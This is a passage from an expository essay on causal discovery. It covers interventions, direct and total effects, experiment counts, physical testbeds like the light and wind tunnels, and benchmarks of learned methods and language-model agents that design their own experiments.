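Choosing settings at random guards against confounding by the pump and the daylight, but not against a current source that interferes with the sensor. To check for this interference, the engineer can put an opaque cover between the lamp and the sensor and repeat the experiment. If the reading still depends on the setting, the current source must be affecting the sensor by some route other than light. She can also record the sensor's temperature and the supply voltage at both settings, though this detects only the side effects she thinks to measure.

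Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation, which looks circular. But according to the encyclopedia, the engineer needs to know how the current source affects the lamp and the sensor, not whether the lamp affects the sensor. This seems right, and it means every experiment relies on some causal knowledge about the apparatus. She can test that knowledge too, as with the cover, but only by relying on other assumptions.

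A natural event can count as an intervention if it meets the account's conditions, so a person does not have to carry it out. Nobody can change the Moon's gravity, but physicists can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would respond if it changed.

Researchers call an intervention that disturbs more than its target "off-target" or "fat-hand". *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) gives the example of CRISPR gene editing, which often knocks out genes that the experimenter did not choose. Sometimes the experimenter does not know what the intervention affected. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes methods for inferring both the targets and the causal graph from the data.

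### Hard and soft interventions

Replacing the lamp's supply is a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how a variable behaves but leaves those causes in place. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) illustrates the difference with income. Assigning people an income at random would be a hard intervention, but it would be hugely expensive and could leave some with too little to live on. Giving a random half of them an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention, because education and family background still affect what they earn.

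The engineer could also leave the lamp on its normal supply and add a small extra current in a random half of the runs. If this makes the lamp one unit brighter, the reading rises by 1 on average in the first lamp model and by 0 in the rival, just as with the hard intervention.

She has to compare the runs by whether she added current rather than by the lamp's brightness. The voltage still affects both the brightness and the reading, so regressing the reading on the brightness gives a slope of 1.44 in the first model and 1.33 in the rival. The added current is an instrument, the kind of variable that can be used in observational data when a confounder is missing. In the first model, the soft test also needs about three times as many readings, 95 per setting instead of 32, because the voltage still affects the sensor by both routes.

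Some variables may allow only soft interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that an experimenter can get someone to believe something, but not independently of that person's other beliefs and experiences.

### Direct and total effects

Now suppose the lamp also warms the sensor, and warmth lowers the reading. An extra unit of brightness adds 1 to the reading through light and subtracts 1 through warmth. A randomised experiment on the brightness would correctly find a total effect of zero, where the total effect covers all paths from the lamp to the reading. But the lamp also has a direct effect of 1, which is its effect when every other variable, including the sensor's temperature, is held fixed.

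To measure the direct effect, the engineer has to hold the temperature constant with a cooler while she varies the brightness. Selecting readings taken at the same temperature instead could mislead her, because an unrecorded draught might affect both the temperature and the reading. The temperature would then be a collider, and selecting on it would make the brightness correlate with the draught.

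Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the engineer includes. If she adds the amount of light reaching the sensor to her list, the lamp has no direct effect on the reading, because it acts only through that light and the temperature.

The encyclopedia describes a similar problem in genetics. One group of genes produces a trait, and a backup group takes over if the first is switched off, so disabling either group alone doesn't affect the trait. But a geneticist who disables the backup group and then switches the main group on and off will see the trait appear and disappear.

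Methods for discovering causal graphs usually assume that effects do not cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness. Engineers often design systems so that effects do cancel, though exact cancellation would be unlikely in a randomly assembled machine. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20°C whatever the weather, so the indoor temperature hardly correlates with the outdoor temperature even though heat passes through the walls.

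### How many experiments are enough

The lamp example starts with a specific pair of variables, but an engineer facing a machine with 16 variables may not know which affect which. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines work out how many experiments she might need. They first presented this result in 2005.

If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to work out the causal relations among N variables, and in the worst case the experimenter needs all of them. For 16 variables, this means 15 experiments. With only 14, she would leave two variables unrandomised and might be unable to tell which of them affects the other.

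If an experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another, the number of experiments she needs for N variables falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, or 5 experiments for 16 variables. An experiment shows whether A affects B only if it randomises A but not B. If it randomises both, it cuts every link between them and gives no information about the pair. If it randomises neither, it can show whether they are directly linked, but perhaps not in which direction.

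An experimenter with 16 variables can choose which to randomise by numbering them from 0 to 15 and writing each number with four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111. In the first experiment, she randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. She randomises variable 1111 every time, so she never sees how the others affect it and needs a fifth run with no intervention. With 15 variables, she can leave out the number 1111, and four experiments are enough.

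Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the case between these extremes. If the experimenter can randomise at most four of the 16 variables at a time, she needs seven experiments.

Soft interventions can reduce the number of experiments further. Eberhardt and Scheines show that one experiment is enough if the experimenter can nudge many variables at once, each by an independent random amount. The nudges do not hide one another's effects because they leave the causal links intact. If she can nudge only one variable per experiment, she still needs N − 1 experiments for N variables. A single large experiment may not be less work, because separating the effects of the nudges takes more complicated statistical tests and larger samples.

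These results assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data. They also assume that each experiment shows without error which variables are independent, as if it had unlimited data. The "5" therefore counts different experimental set-ups, each of which might need hundreds of readings.

The figures are also for the worst case, in which every pair of variables has a direct link. Most machines have fewer direct links. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) cites a 2019 proof that for one standard type of random graph, the average number of interventions needed does not grow with the number of variables. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019) describes how an engineer who can run only a few experiments can choose the ones that settle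 the direction of as many links as possible. The engineer can also save effort by choosing each experiment after seeing the results of the last.

*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that with hidden common causes, N − 1 single-variable experiments on N variables are in general no longer enough, but N are. This holds for a type of graph that does not always show which effects are direct. The lamp and the sensor are two variables, so N − 1 is one experiment, but if setting the brightness has no effect on the sensor's output, the engineer also has to force that output.

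### Different structures, identical experiments

When variables have hidden common causes, even an experiment on every variable can miss a direct effect. Eberhardt describes two systems, each with three components, A, B and C, that are either on or off. In both systems, A affects B and B affects C. One hidden variable affects A and C, and another affects B and C. A also affects C directly in only one of them.

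Setting A does not show whether the direct effect exists, because A affects C through B either way. Setting B removes that path, but A and C still correlate through their hidden common cause. Setting C removes every causal influence on C, including any direct effect of A. Eberhardt chose the probabilities so that the two systems produce identical results in all three experiments and in passive observation, so no statistical method could distinguish them using those data.

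Setting A and B together does distinguish the two systems. In the system without the direct effect, C is on in 80% of runs when B is on, whether A is on or off. In the system with the direct effect, when B is on, C is on in 80% of runs if A is on and 77.75% if A is off. Detecting a difference this small would take about 5,200 runs per setting, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before.

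Eberhardt conjectured that such pairs of systems exist for any number of variables, but proved only a weaker result, about methods that check which variables are independent in each experiment. If hidden common causes are possible and nothing is known about the form of the equations, these methods can need N experiments to identify the graph among N variables, and some of those experiments have to set nearly all the variables at once. A machine with 16 variables could need 16 experiments, including one that sets 15 of the variables.

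This is unnecessary if the engineer can assume that the system is linear, because the effects along a path can then be multiplied. Suppose setting A one unit higher raises B by 2, and setting B one unit higher raises C by 3. The path through B should raise C by 6 for each unit of A. If setting A one unit higher raises C by 7, the remaining 1 is the direct effect. Eberhardt reports that in linear systems, single-variable experiments are always sufficient, even with hidden common causes, feedback and exact cancellation.

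Without such an assumption, some direct effects cannot be detected by any hard intervention on the recorded variables. In another of Eberhardt's examples, A makes C more likely under some hidden conditions and less likely under others. With B on, turning A on raises the probability of C from 80% to 90% in a quarter of runs and lowers it from 80% to 70% in another quarter. In the remaining half, smaller changes also cancel out. The average effect is zero, so setting A and B together does not reveal that A affects C.

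Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* shows that a soft intervention can reveal the effect in a similar system. Changing how B responds to its causes changes which hidden conditions go with B being on, and the increases and decreases no longer balance. But the intervention Eberhardt describes changes the probability of C by only about 0.2 percentage points in the affected cases, which would be very hard to detect in practice.

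Eberhardt concludes that experiments cannot be a gold standard for causal discovery without assumptions about the system. The examples establish this, but they need finely balanced probabilities, and Eberhardt does not know how common such cases are. Missing a direct effect that averages zero does not matter to someone who only wants to control C on average, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why C came on in a particular run. Similarly, a patient would care whether a treatment does nothing or saves half the patients and kills the other half.

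### Feedback and coarse variables

Many machines contain feedback, which most of these results exclude. Suppose a controller dims the lamp by one unit for every unit the reading rises. If the engineer adds enough current to brighten the lamp by one unit without the controller, the controller dims it as the reading rises, and both brightness and reading settle only half a unit higher. If she sets the brightness herself, she cuts the loop and finds that each unit of brightness adds 1 to the reading. She needs the first result to predict how the running machine will respond to extra current, and the second to design a new controller.

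Feedback also makes it harder to discover an unknown graph. According to *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), only a handful of studies design experiments for systems with feedback. One earlier method lets the experimenter limit how many variables she sets at once, but the limit can't be smaller than the largest group of variables that all affect one another, which could include most of the variables in a tightly coupled machine.

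A variable may also be too coarse to set in one definite way. Suppose the lamp has red and blue bulbs, "brightness" means their total light, and the sensor reading rises by 1.5 for each unit of red light and by 0.5 for each unit of blue. Raising the brightness by one unit can then raise the reading by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the mix. Two careful engineers could get different answers because they used different mixes, and taking more readings would only make each more confident in their own answer. They need to replace brightness with a separate variable for each color, or state which mix they used.

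Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave a medical example in 2004. Total cholesterol combines types that have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of lowering it depends on which type a treatment lowers. This ambiguity is hard to notice in advance because a log of total cholesterol or total brightness looks like a log of any other variable.

### Blocking a chain reaction

Causes are much easier to work out in some physical systems than in others. In *Causal Discovery in Action*, Panayiotou and Şimşek (2026) study chain reactions like those in Rube Goldberg machines, where a ball might strike a domino, which presses a button, which opens a gate. Their method is to hold one object in place, run the machine, and record which objects move. They don't need to know when the objects moved or which ones touched each other.

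If the experimenter holds the domino, the ball still moves but the button and the gate do not, so both are downstream of the domino. If she holds the button, the ball and the domino still move but the gate does not. The domino's effect on the gate therefore passes through the button, so she draws arrows from domino to button and from button to gate, but none from domino to gate.

Real machines sometimes fail on their own. If the ball misses while the experimenter is holding the button, the domino stays still and might look downstream of the button. Repeating the run corrects this. An object that really is downstream never moves when she blocks its trigger, so one run in which the domino moves while she holds the button proves that the domino does not depend on it. The only possible error is therefore to mistake an independent object for a downstream one.

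Panayiotou and Şimşek tested this in six simulated machines with 4 to 24 objects, shifting the objects slightly at random before each run. With the largest shifts they tried, blocking each object once or twice recovered the whole graph at least 95% of the time. With smaller shifts, the smallest machine needed up to four blocks per object. The method needed far fewer blocks than its mathematical guarantee requires. For a machine with 11 objects, the guarantee requires about 17 blocks per object to reach 95%, but one was enough.

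They compared blocking with two methods that relied only on observation but received perfect information about collisions and timing. On the largest machine, blocking had an F1 score of 0.998, while the better observational method scored 0.69. F1 penalises both missing and false arrows and has a maximum of 1. The observational methods made errors when two buttons were pressed at the same moment and each released a different object elsewhere, because neither timing nor contact showed which button had released which object.

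Several features of these machines make recovery easy. Blocking an object completely stops everything downstream, which is far easier to detect than a shift of 2 percentage points. Nothing upstream responds to what happens downstream, and the experimenter can see and block every object. Each object also has only one trigger. If either of two buttons could open the gate, it would still open when she blocked one, so she would have to block both to see an effect. Panayiotou and Şimşek note that allowing more than one trigger would require experiments on sets of objects, and the number of sets grows quickly with the size of the machine.

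Passive observation can also work in these machines, given enough runs, if every object sometimes fails by chance, because a domino that fails to fall has the same consequences as one that somebody holds. If some objects never fail, the log may not contain the cases needed to test the hypothesis.

The simulator also makes every intervention perfect, because it holds an object in place by switching off the physics that acts on it, without affecting anything else. Someone who reaches into a real machine to hold a domino might shake the table and set off the button. To test how well a method works despite such side effects, researchers need real equipment whose causal relationships they already know, such as the light and wind tunnels in which Bai tested forecasting models.

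## Physical test systems with known causes

Researchers can score a method that infers causes only if they already know the true causes, and for most real datasets nobody does. They therefore test new methods mainly on simulated data, where they know the causes because they wrote the equations that generated the data. But a simulation leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, and it can contain patterns that real data lack.

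The first lamp model has such a pattern. Its voltage has variance 1, its brightness 2 and its sensor reading 6, so sorting the variables by variance puts every cause before its effects. This is common in simulated linear systems, because each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise. Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that this pattern explained much of the success on simulated data of some methods for discovering causal graphs. On a real machine, the order depends on the units. If the engineer recorded the sensor reading in units ten times as large, its variance would fall from 6 to 0.06, and sorting would put it before its causes.

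### The wind tunnel and the light tunnel

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two machines they built to provide real data with known causes. Each is a small computer-controlled laboratory based on well-understood physics.

In the wind tunnel, two fans push air past barometers, a hatch controls an extra opening to the outside, and a microphone picks up the noise of the fans and of a speaker. The experimenter can set 21 of the tunnel's 32 variables, and the other 11 are sensor measurements.

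In the light tunnel, a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarizers, filters that together dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the polarizers, and a camera at the far end takes pictures. The tunnel has 41 variables besides the images. Experimenters can set 32 of them, including sensor properties such as exposure time, which changes a reading without changing the light.

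The machines run experiments unattended and can record millions of measurements a day. Researchers can also add causal links of their choice to the physical ones by having a machine's computer make one variable depend on another. In one set-up of the wind tunnel, the computer keeps adjusting the fans to hold the pressure constant, so the fans and the pressure affect each other.

### Checking the arrows

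Gamella and colleagues drew a causal graph of each machine from physics, the components' specifications and experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that, for at least some settings, changing X while holding every other variable fixed changes the distribution of later measurements of Y.

They then checked each arrow with a randomised experiment. They chose two complete settings of the machine that differed only in X. Before each measurement, the computer picked one of the two at random, waited a random time of up to a second, applied the setting, and recorded Y after a fixed delay. They used a statistical test to compare the readings under the two settings.

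All 57 arrows in the light tunnel's basic graph passed, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹. In the wind tunnel, 41 of 42 passed easily. The exception was the exhaust fan's effect on the pressure at the intake, which had a p-value of 0.082. The data came from a windy day in Zurich, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan's effect was only a few pascals. A more powerful test gave a p-value of 0.029. That is weak evidence, given the number of arrows tested and the choice of a second test, but a fan at one end of a tunnel could plausibly affect the pressure at the other on physical grounds.

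A missing arrow means only that nobody has confirmed an effect. The effect could exist but be too small to detect. The graphs also leave out unmeasured common causes, such as the weather, which changes all the barometer readings together. An arrow that a method reports but the graph lacks counts as a mistake, though the effect could be real.

### What the first methods found

Gamella and colleagues tried three methods for discovering causal graphs. They ran GES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, on 10,000 measurements from one experiment in the light tunnel, treating them as observational. For UT-IGSP, they added 1,000 measurements from each of several other experiments, without specifying which variable each experiment had changed. The published UT-IGSP result is the best from a range of settings, and an analyst who didn't know the true graph could not have identified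 it as the best.

Both methods recovered the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's three colours on the light sensors and on the current the lamp draws. They had trouble with the small LEDs beside the sensors, whose effect is noticeable only when the main lamp is dim or the polarizers block most of its light. They also had trouble with the polarizers, and the physics explains why. With the polarizers at angles θ₁ and θ₂, the light that gets through is approximately

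I = β₁ cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is the light that leaks through even when the polarizers are crossed. If both angles vary uniformly around the full circle, the light is statistically independent of each angle taken alone, and a linear regression on both finds no effect of either. Yet with the second polarizer fixed at 0°, turning the first from 0° to 90° takes the light from its maximum to its minimum. An experiment that holds one angle fixed detects this easily, but GES and UT-IGSP, as used here, assumed linear effects.

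The third method, PCMCI+, used a time series of 10,000 measurements from the wind tunnel. It found few of the true arrows and did about as well as random guessing, although it is meant for this kind of data. The version used tested only for linear relationships, which may partly explain the poor result.

Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, gave the clearest example of a failure that simulation did not reveal. Gamella and colleagues ran a symbolic regression method five times on 1,000 real measurements of light and polarizer angles. It returned a different formula each time, though all fitted about equally well. On simulated data that followed the cosine law with added Gaussian noise, it found the correct formula in every run. The law fits the real measurements very well (R² of 0.99), so a researcher with only the simulation would have had no reason to expect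 the failure.

### Measuring invariance

Invariant causal prediction assumes that an outcome keeps the same relationship to its causes when other things change, and researchers can check this assumption directly in the light tunnel. Gamella and colleagues fitted linear models to 100 measurements to predict the infrared reading of the first light sensor. They then tested the models on new measurements from the same distribution and on measurements taken after interventions on the lamp, the sensors' exposure times or a polarizer.

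The model that used only the three lamp colours, which are direct causes of the infrared reading, was the most stable. Models that also used other sensor readings were more accurate on the training distribution, but their errors grew when an intervention affected those readings. For example, the same sensor's visible-light reading probably helps because it responds to lamp fluctuations that the colour settings don't capture. But changing the visible-light exposure time changes that reading and not the infrared one.

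A model can be stable without being causal if a common cause is hidden. In the earlier example of two factories whose supply voltages have variances of 1 and 4, suppose nobody records the voltage. The table shows the mean squared error when each of three slopes is used to predict the reading from the brightness.

| Slope | First factory | Second factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true effect of the lamp) | 2 | 5 |
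| 1.5 (best fit in the first factory) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The perfectly stable slope is twice the true effect. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that moves gradually from the best average fit towards a stable slope. The researchers treat stability as a goal in its own right and give extra conditions under which the stable slope is also the causal effect. The lamp does not meet these conditions because the factories differ in the hidden voltage. If they differed only in a random extra current to the lamp, the stable slope would be 1.

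An engineer with a few labelled readings from a new setting could use them to choose between a stable model and a more accurate but fragile one. Kostin and colleagues point out that she needs a carefully designed selection procedure to choose reliably with on the order of 1/Δ readings, where Δ is the difference between the two models' errors in the new setting. Comparing average errors may take on the order of 1/Δ² readings, or roughly 10,000 instead of 100 when Δ = 0.01. Unlimited data from the old setting would not lower the 1/Δ requirement. If she has fewer readings than that, knowing the causes may not help her choose, but a wrong choice would also add little error.

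### Recovering causes from images

The methods described so far start with a table whose columns are already meaningful variables. Causal representation learning tries to find such variables in raw data, for example the positions of objects in a video. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of these methods on the light tunnel. The methods had to recover the five inputs that determine each image: the three lamp colours and the two polarizer angles.

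They also made a synthetic copy of the tunnel, in which a small neural network generated the images and equations generated the sensor readings, without noise. They programmed the causal links among the five inputs in both versions, so the test could not show whether the methods' assumptions about such links are realistic. It tested only whether the methods could recover the inputs from the images and readings.

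| Method | Extra information it received | Result in the tunnel | Result on the synthetic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Which experiment each image came from, with one experiment per input | Correlation with true inputs: 0.29 | Correlation: 0.89 |
| Multiview | Sensor readings, and which inputs they share with the images | Found the colours but not the angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | Which input, if any, the experimenter set at each moment | R² with true inputs: 0.09 | R²: 0.12 |

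The first two methods each received 60,000 observations, and CITRIS received a time series. The contrastive method assumes that the same inputs always produce exactly the same image, which is false for a real camera and a flickering lamp. It succeeded on the noiseless copy, which suggests that noise caused its failure in the tunnel. Its five runs in the tunnel also produced very different causal graphs.

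The multiview failure is stranger. The method is designed to extract what two kinds of data have in common. For the polarizer angles, these were images and readings from a sensor that measures the angle almost perfectly. The method learned to recover the angle from the sensor readings but not from the images, although an identical network trained with the true angles as labels could find it there.

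Gamella and colleagues first reproduced the methods' original simulated results. They also searched over many settings and got help from the developers of two of the methods. In its original tests, CITRIS had used the true inputs to select the best trained model. Gamella and colleagues left this step out, and an analyst with real data would not have those inputs either. They could not explain why CITRIS failed, and they don't rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped it or the multiview method.

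### Rankings that change on real data

Newer methods for discovering causal graphs are often neural networks trained on huge numbers of simulated systems. Their test scores are hard to interpret because the test systems may resemble the training systems. Once a benchmark is public, developers may also train on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 old and new methods in *CausalArena*, using 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 random ones, 100 based on everyday operations such as hospital care, and 100 based on scientific formulas. They released half of the systems and kept the rest for later tests.

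Each method received 1,000 rows of observational data per system. Methods that could use interventions had a second test with 800 observational rows and 200 interventional rows marked with the variables that had been set. Li and colleagues then applied the methods to 13 real datasets, including recordings from both tunnels. The table shows the F1 scores of three pretrained networks on observational data.

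| Method | Random systems | Operations | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The three methods ranked in the opposite order on real data from their order on random systems. FoundCause was the best of all the methods on each kind of simulated system, and CDFM was the best on real data. On the real datasets that included interventions, using them helped some methods, and TabCausal then led with a score of 0.46.

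Li and colleagues also included a deliberately naive control, which puts the variables in a random order and regresses each on those before it. On the random systems, its F1 score was 0.28, the same as that of NOTEARS, a well-known optimisation method, and higher than LiNGAM's 0.21. But the control produced many more false arrows, which F1 penalises less than a plain count of errors does.

Scores on real data varied widely between datasets, and the "true" graphs of several datasets are expert opinions that nobody has checked by experiment. Low scores on those datasets could be partly due to errors in the graphs. The tunnels have a more reliable graph, and researchers can reprogram them to produce data that no developer has trained on.

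### Learning from experiments on other variables

Sometimes an experimenter can't set the variable she cares about but can set others. In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) trained a network for this situation. It works much like Do-PFN but can take several tables at once, each from a different experiment and labeled with the variable the experimenter set and the values she chose.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding such experiments never increases an ideal predictor's expected squared error, averaged over the systems in its prior. But the error may stay the same. If the hidden confounder affects X and Y, for example, an experiment on a third variable unconnected to both gives no information about the confounder.

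Experimental data greatly improved predictions in simulated linear systems. CIDER-FM predicted average outcomes under intervention with a mean R² of 0.675, while a matching model trained and tested on the same number of rows of purely observational data scored −0.016. The gap was much smaller in more complicated simulated systems, where only individual outcomes could be scored, with 0.245 for CIDER-FM and 0.224 for the observational model.

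In the light tunnel, the task was to predict the last sensor's visible-light reading after someone set the red LEDs, given the green and blue settings. Gao and colleagues withheld the polarizer angles, which limited every method's accuracy. They used a simulator of the tunnel to choose CIDER-FM's input, which was observational data together with experiments on the green LEDs. CIDER-FM reached an R² of 0.367, compared with 0.360 for its observation-only twin, which is no detectable gain given standard errors of about 0.026. Both scored much higher than TabPFN, a network for ordinary prediction (0.156), but only slightly higher than Bayesian linear regression (0.338).

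One of the rival networks, Graph4CFM, accepts information about which variables affect which, and true information even made it perform worse. Its R² was 0.334 without any, 0.259 when Gao and colleagues told it that red affects the reading, and 0.199 when they told it that all three colours do. The withheld polarizers may have contributed to the poor results, because the network's training had not included hidden causes.

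### Experiments with unknown targets

Experimenters don't always know which variables an intervention directly affected. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers both these targets and the causal graph. For each variable, the method scores how well every possible set of direct causes explains the data, under every possible assumption about which experiments set that variable. It then picks one set of causes per variable to get the best total score without creating a loop.

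The test used ten variables from the light tunnel: the three colour settings, the lamp's current and six light readings. The computer had made green depend on red, and blue depend on green. These two links and the 21 physical effects of the colours on the seven sensors make 23 true links. The method received 10,000 reference measurements and 10,000 from each of three experiments, which had set red, green and blue independently of their usual causes. Its input identified which measurements belonged to each group and which group was the reference, but not which variables the experiments had set.

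The method recovered all 23 links in the right direction at every setting Xu and colleagues tried. At the strictest setting, it added four false links, compared with at least six for GnIES and seven for UT-IGSP, which received the same information. The true links cover every pair of a colour and a sensor, so each false link must join either two sensors or red and blue. The lamp's flicker could plausibly explain links between sensors, because the sensors share it and the method assumes there are no hidden common causes.

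An older method, GIES, matched this result in about a second when Xu and colleagues gave it the targets. Their own method ran for an hour at each setting without proving that it had found the best-scoring graph. The advance is therefore that their method does not need the targets. The test also suited a method that assumes linear effects, because the polarizers stayed fixed.

### Removing transistors from a chip

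A method can pass tests like these and still leave a researcher with a poor understanding of the system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip. Engineers know how the chip works in complete detail, and the simulation gave them the state of every transistor while it ran three video games.

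One of their experiments copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage. They removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. The intervention was perfect and the causal finding is correct, but it would probably not generalise to other games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as a step in adding two numbers, so it would be misleading to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. Other standard analyses, including several based on correlations, also found real patterns in the chip's activity without revealing how it processes information.

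A benchmark that scores arrows would not catch this mistake, because an arrow from the transistor to Donkey Kong would be correct and a method that reported it would get full marks. In the tunnels the problem hardly arises, because variables like "fan power" and "air pressure" already correspond to how the machine works. In a brain or a neural network, finding the right variables is much of the task.

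### Whether results carry over

The main objection to the tunnels is that they are too simple. A network of genes has hundreds of variables, many of them unmeasured, and a method that handles a lamp and some sensors may fail on it. In their paper on the chambers, Gamella and colleagues accept this and explain that the machine has to be small for people to be sure of its true graph. Detailed simulators of the climate or of gene regulation are closer to the intended uses, but it can be impossible to tell whether their assumptions hold or how much a false assumption would affect a method's results.

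They reply that failure is still informative. A method meant to work in many settings should also work in an easy one, so failure in the tunnel is a reason to expect problems elsewhere. Gamella and colleagues go further in the 2025 test, saying that only a negative result is truly informative.

That seems too strong in both directions. Recovering 23 links is at least evidence that the method doesn't depend on exactly Gaussian noise or other conveniences of simulated data. And some failures reveal little about other systems, because a linear method that misses the polarizers may work well on a machine whose effects are linear. Failures are most useful when their cause is known. The contrastive method's failure is one example, because the method succeeded on the noiseless copy and its developers therefore have a specific problem to fix.

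## Learned agents that run their own experiments

In the tunnel tests, people chose the experiments and the methods only analysed the results. An agent that runs its own experiments has to form hypotheses, choose an intervention, read the result, revise its hypotheses, and decide whether to continue. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings of an expert could do this in small simulated systems. Language-model agents now attempt it on laboratory equipment.

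Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, was an early machine that completed the whole loop of hypothesis and experiment. It looked for the unidentified genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. It used a model of yeast metabolism to propose candidates, grew strains that lacked those genes, and compared their growth. The measurements supported 12 of its 20 hypotheses. People had supplied the model of metabolism and a single type of experiment, so Adam could make only a few kinds of mistakes.

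An agent with the lamp's log would start by listing hypotheses that fit it, such as the two lamp machines. It would then choose an intervention that separates them well, in this case setting the brightness directly rather than raising the supply voltage. After seeing the result, it would drop or revise the hypotheses whose predictions were poor. It should stop when the remaining hypotheses imply the same answer to whatever it needs to know, or when it lacks the resources to separate them.

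An agent may overlook the right hypothesis, choose an experiment that can't distinguish between its hypotheses, misread the result, or stop too early. Its final answer doesn't show which of these errors occurred, and it may be right despite them. Researchers therefore test agents on simulated systems with known causes and record every step.

### Good predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts language-model agents in a simulated crystal laboratory. In each episode, a random structural causal model of three to seven variables links properties such as temperature and radiation to a crystal's resonance frequency. The agent sees some earlier measurements, can adjust some properties of one crystal, and must predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. At each step it also writes its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency,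 so the researchers can score the graph separately from the prediction.

GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, did better than the other three models tested, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3.5. With six variables and only observational data, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.471. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

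People often quote the first of these results, but the agent ran no experiments in that condition, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent experiments. It shows that an accurate prediction is weak evidence of a correct graph, because the agent needs only the equation for frequency to predict the frequency, whereas the F1 score covers every arrow in the graph.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen sequence of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. They conclude that an agent learns more about the structure by choosing experiments than by receiving someone else's results. That may be right, although the experiments also differed between the two conditions.

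### Experiments without controls

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a narrower task, which makes it easier to see where they fail. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome Y and estimate their effects, with a budget for buying observational data and more expensive experiments. In an experiment, the agent chooses which variables to set and picks two settings, and the simulator randomly assigns half the cases to each. The variables have meaningless names, so remembered facts don't help. The study covered 13 models and 6,727 episodes, 3,802 of them with linear systems and the rest with non-linear effects on Y.

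The main risk is that the agent mistakes a total effect for a direct one. To prevent this, it has to vary one variable while holding the others fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given ready-made data on 15 systems. When the data came from experiments that held the other variables fixed, the model found exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 systems. When the data came from experiments on the same systems that let the other variables respond, it did so in 9. The second set of data was accurate, but it measured total effects, and the model could have obtained better data. With only 15 systems, chance could account for part of the gap.

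In the full task, Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first step where the agent failed. They attributed 94.4% of the errors in linear systems and 84.5% in non-linear systems to experimental design, because the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without controls, or had used too few cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors, so the 94.4% figure largely describes that model. The figure also leaves out the observational data. These systems have no hidden confounders, so an agent can find direct effects by regression, without any experiment. Liu and colleagues ran that regression on the data the agents had already acquired, and gave the agents credit wherever it produced the right answer. The share of errors due to design then fell from 94.0% to 31.3%, and in most of the other cases the agent had enough data but hadn't analysed it properly. This is generous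 to the agents, which never ran the regression, but it changes the diagnosis, because they could have found the answer by experiment or by regression and often did neither.

A simple script that took the second route found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. In a small comparison, six language models with larger budgets did so in 16 of 48 episodes.

A larger budget helped the agents test more variables, but they still rarely used controls. When the budget was 125 times larger, the share of linear systems they solved exactly rose from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of those episodes included at least one controlled experiment.

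Newer models do better. In the non-linear systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically ran no controlled experiments unless told to, while GPT-6 Astra ran nine per episode and Claude Fable 5.1 ran eight. In one of the linear tests, GPT-6 Astra also found exactly the right causes in every system.

### Fixing a system without explaining it

Engineers often want an agent to repair something, which doesn't require knowing the whole causal graph. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a fix. The simulator then applies the fix, which passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. The agent also has to identify a signal of the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each relevant control acts.

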